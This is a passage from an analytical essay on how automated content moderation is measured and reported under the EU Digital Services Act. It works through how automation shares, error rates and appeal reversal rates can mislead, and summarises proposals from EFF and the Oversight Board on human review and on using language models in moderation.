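The DSA has produced two large sources of data: a public database of platforms' statements of reasons, and the platforms' transparency reports, which give totals. The European Commission says the reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, as Article 15 requires. Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to report, among other things, how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Tonneau and colleagues based their staffing estimates on counts of this kind.

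Until recently, each company presented these numbers in its own way. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The largest platforms must publish twice a year, and others at least once a year. The format has separate tables for automated decisions, appeals and staff, with accuracy, precision and recall for each language.

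Common tables help, but companies can still count different things. *Trading nuance for scale?* mentions 2023 research which found that X reported entirely manual moderation in the database but acknowledged using automated tools in its transparency reports. X may have meant that a person made each final decision after software found the post. If so, both statements could be true, but someone who used only the database would conclude that X used no automation.

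Spam makes the share of automated decisions even harder to interpret. Article 17 doesn't require statements of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which platforms mostly remove automatically. Suppose a platform uses software to remove a million pieces of spam, and also removes 100,000 other posts. Software finds 90,000 of those posts and makes the final decision on 60,000. The platform could report that it automates 96% of removals if it counts spam, or 60% if it doesn't. Excluding spam but counting every post that software found would give 90%.

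Stated error rates vary just as much with the definition. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for EFF, cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". That could mean 77% of the deleted posts were harmless, or that the software deleted 77% of all harmless posts it checked. The first reading is much more plausible, because the second would have wiped out most Arabic conversation on the platform. The first reading would also mean a precision of 23%, not far from the 19% in the earlier example.

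A platform that counts only successful appeals as errors can miss most of its wrong removals. If the classifier in that example acted alone, it would wrongly remove 9,970 of 12,370 posts, an error rate of 81%. If 5% of the affected authors appealed and won, and nobody else appealed, the platform would report an error rate of 4%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate further.

Reversal rates overstate how often platforms make wrong decisions, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This suggests that the platforms' own appeals miss many mistakes, at least in the cases that users take further.

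The table shows two imaginary platforms with similar reversal rates. Each removes 10,000 posts and reverses a removal only if it was wrong.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly removed authors who appeal | 50% | 50% |
| Rightly removed authors who appeal | 5% | 20% |
| Total appeals | 950 | 2,900 |
| Appeals that succeed | 53% | 52% |

Platform B makes three times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is slightly lower because more of its users appeal without good grounds. To compare the two, a regulator would need experts to recheck a random sample of removals from each, including those nobody appealed. The experts would have to use the same definition of a mistake and report results separately for each category and language.

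### What EFF and the Oversight Board propose

EFF wants a person to have a larger role than the DSA requires. Article 20(6) requires qualified supervision of complaints, while EFF says that human moderators should decide appeals promptly and that users should be able to explain the context of their posts. Under EFF's proposal, the poet could have pointed to the other seven images. EFF also wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, and to audit their systems for bias, with particular attention to conflict zones, marginalised communities and languages with little training data. It says companies that buy moderation from outside vendors should audit the vendors too.

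EFF endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards drawn up with civil society groups. Under these principles, companies should use automation to find or remove posts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality, whether or not people review the results. Green likewise holds that a reviewer doesn't excuse a bad tool. But a strict reading of the principles could rule out a classifier that is wrong about most of its flags and still saves moderators from reading a million posts. Putting a post in a review queue should probably require much less confidence than removing it.

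EFF's advice to lawmakers is more cautious. It opposes laws that require automated moderation, either explicitly or in effect. A very short removal deadline with a heavy fine could in effect require automation, because no company could hire enough moderators to meet the deadline. EFF also opposes attempts to control a platform's technical design to favour or suppress particular speech. Following this advice would make it hard to adopt all of Green's proposal for public approval, though governments could still require companies to publish audits.

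The Oversight Board is more willing to accept automated decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, written after Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that the models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language. They called for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating, and asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

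On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on language models in moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, and which cases should go to a person. It also asks how companies should test the models, explain their use to people and handle appeals. The Board plans to issue guidance for the whole industry.

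CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, sent a submission about harmful posts that stay up. It describes users who replace "Jews" with a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds similar, and says that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. People harmed by such posts also need an explanation and a way to get the decision to leave them up changed, but a system built around appeals from users whose posts were removed does nothing for them. Article 20 of the DSA helps only if somebody has already reported the post.

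The Board will use its early access to Meta's new system, where it could find problems that outside researchers can't see. But that access is confidential, and Meta funds the Board through a trust. Unless Meta also publishes the test results that the co-chairs asked for, outsiders will have little way to check the Board's assessment of the system.
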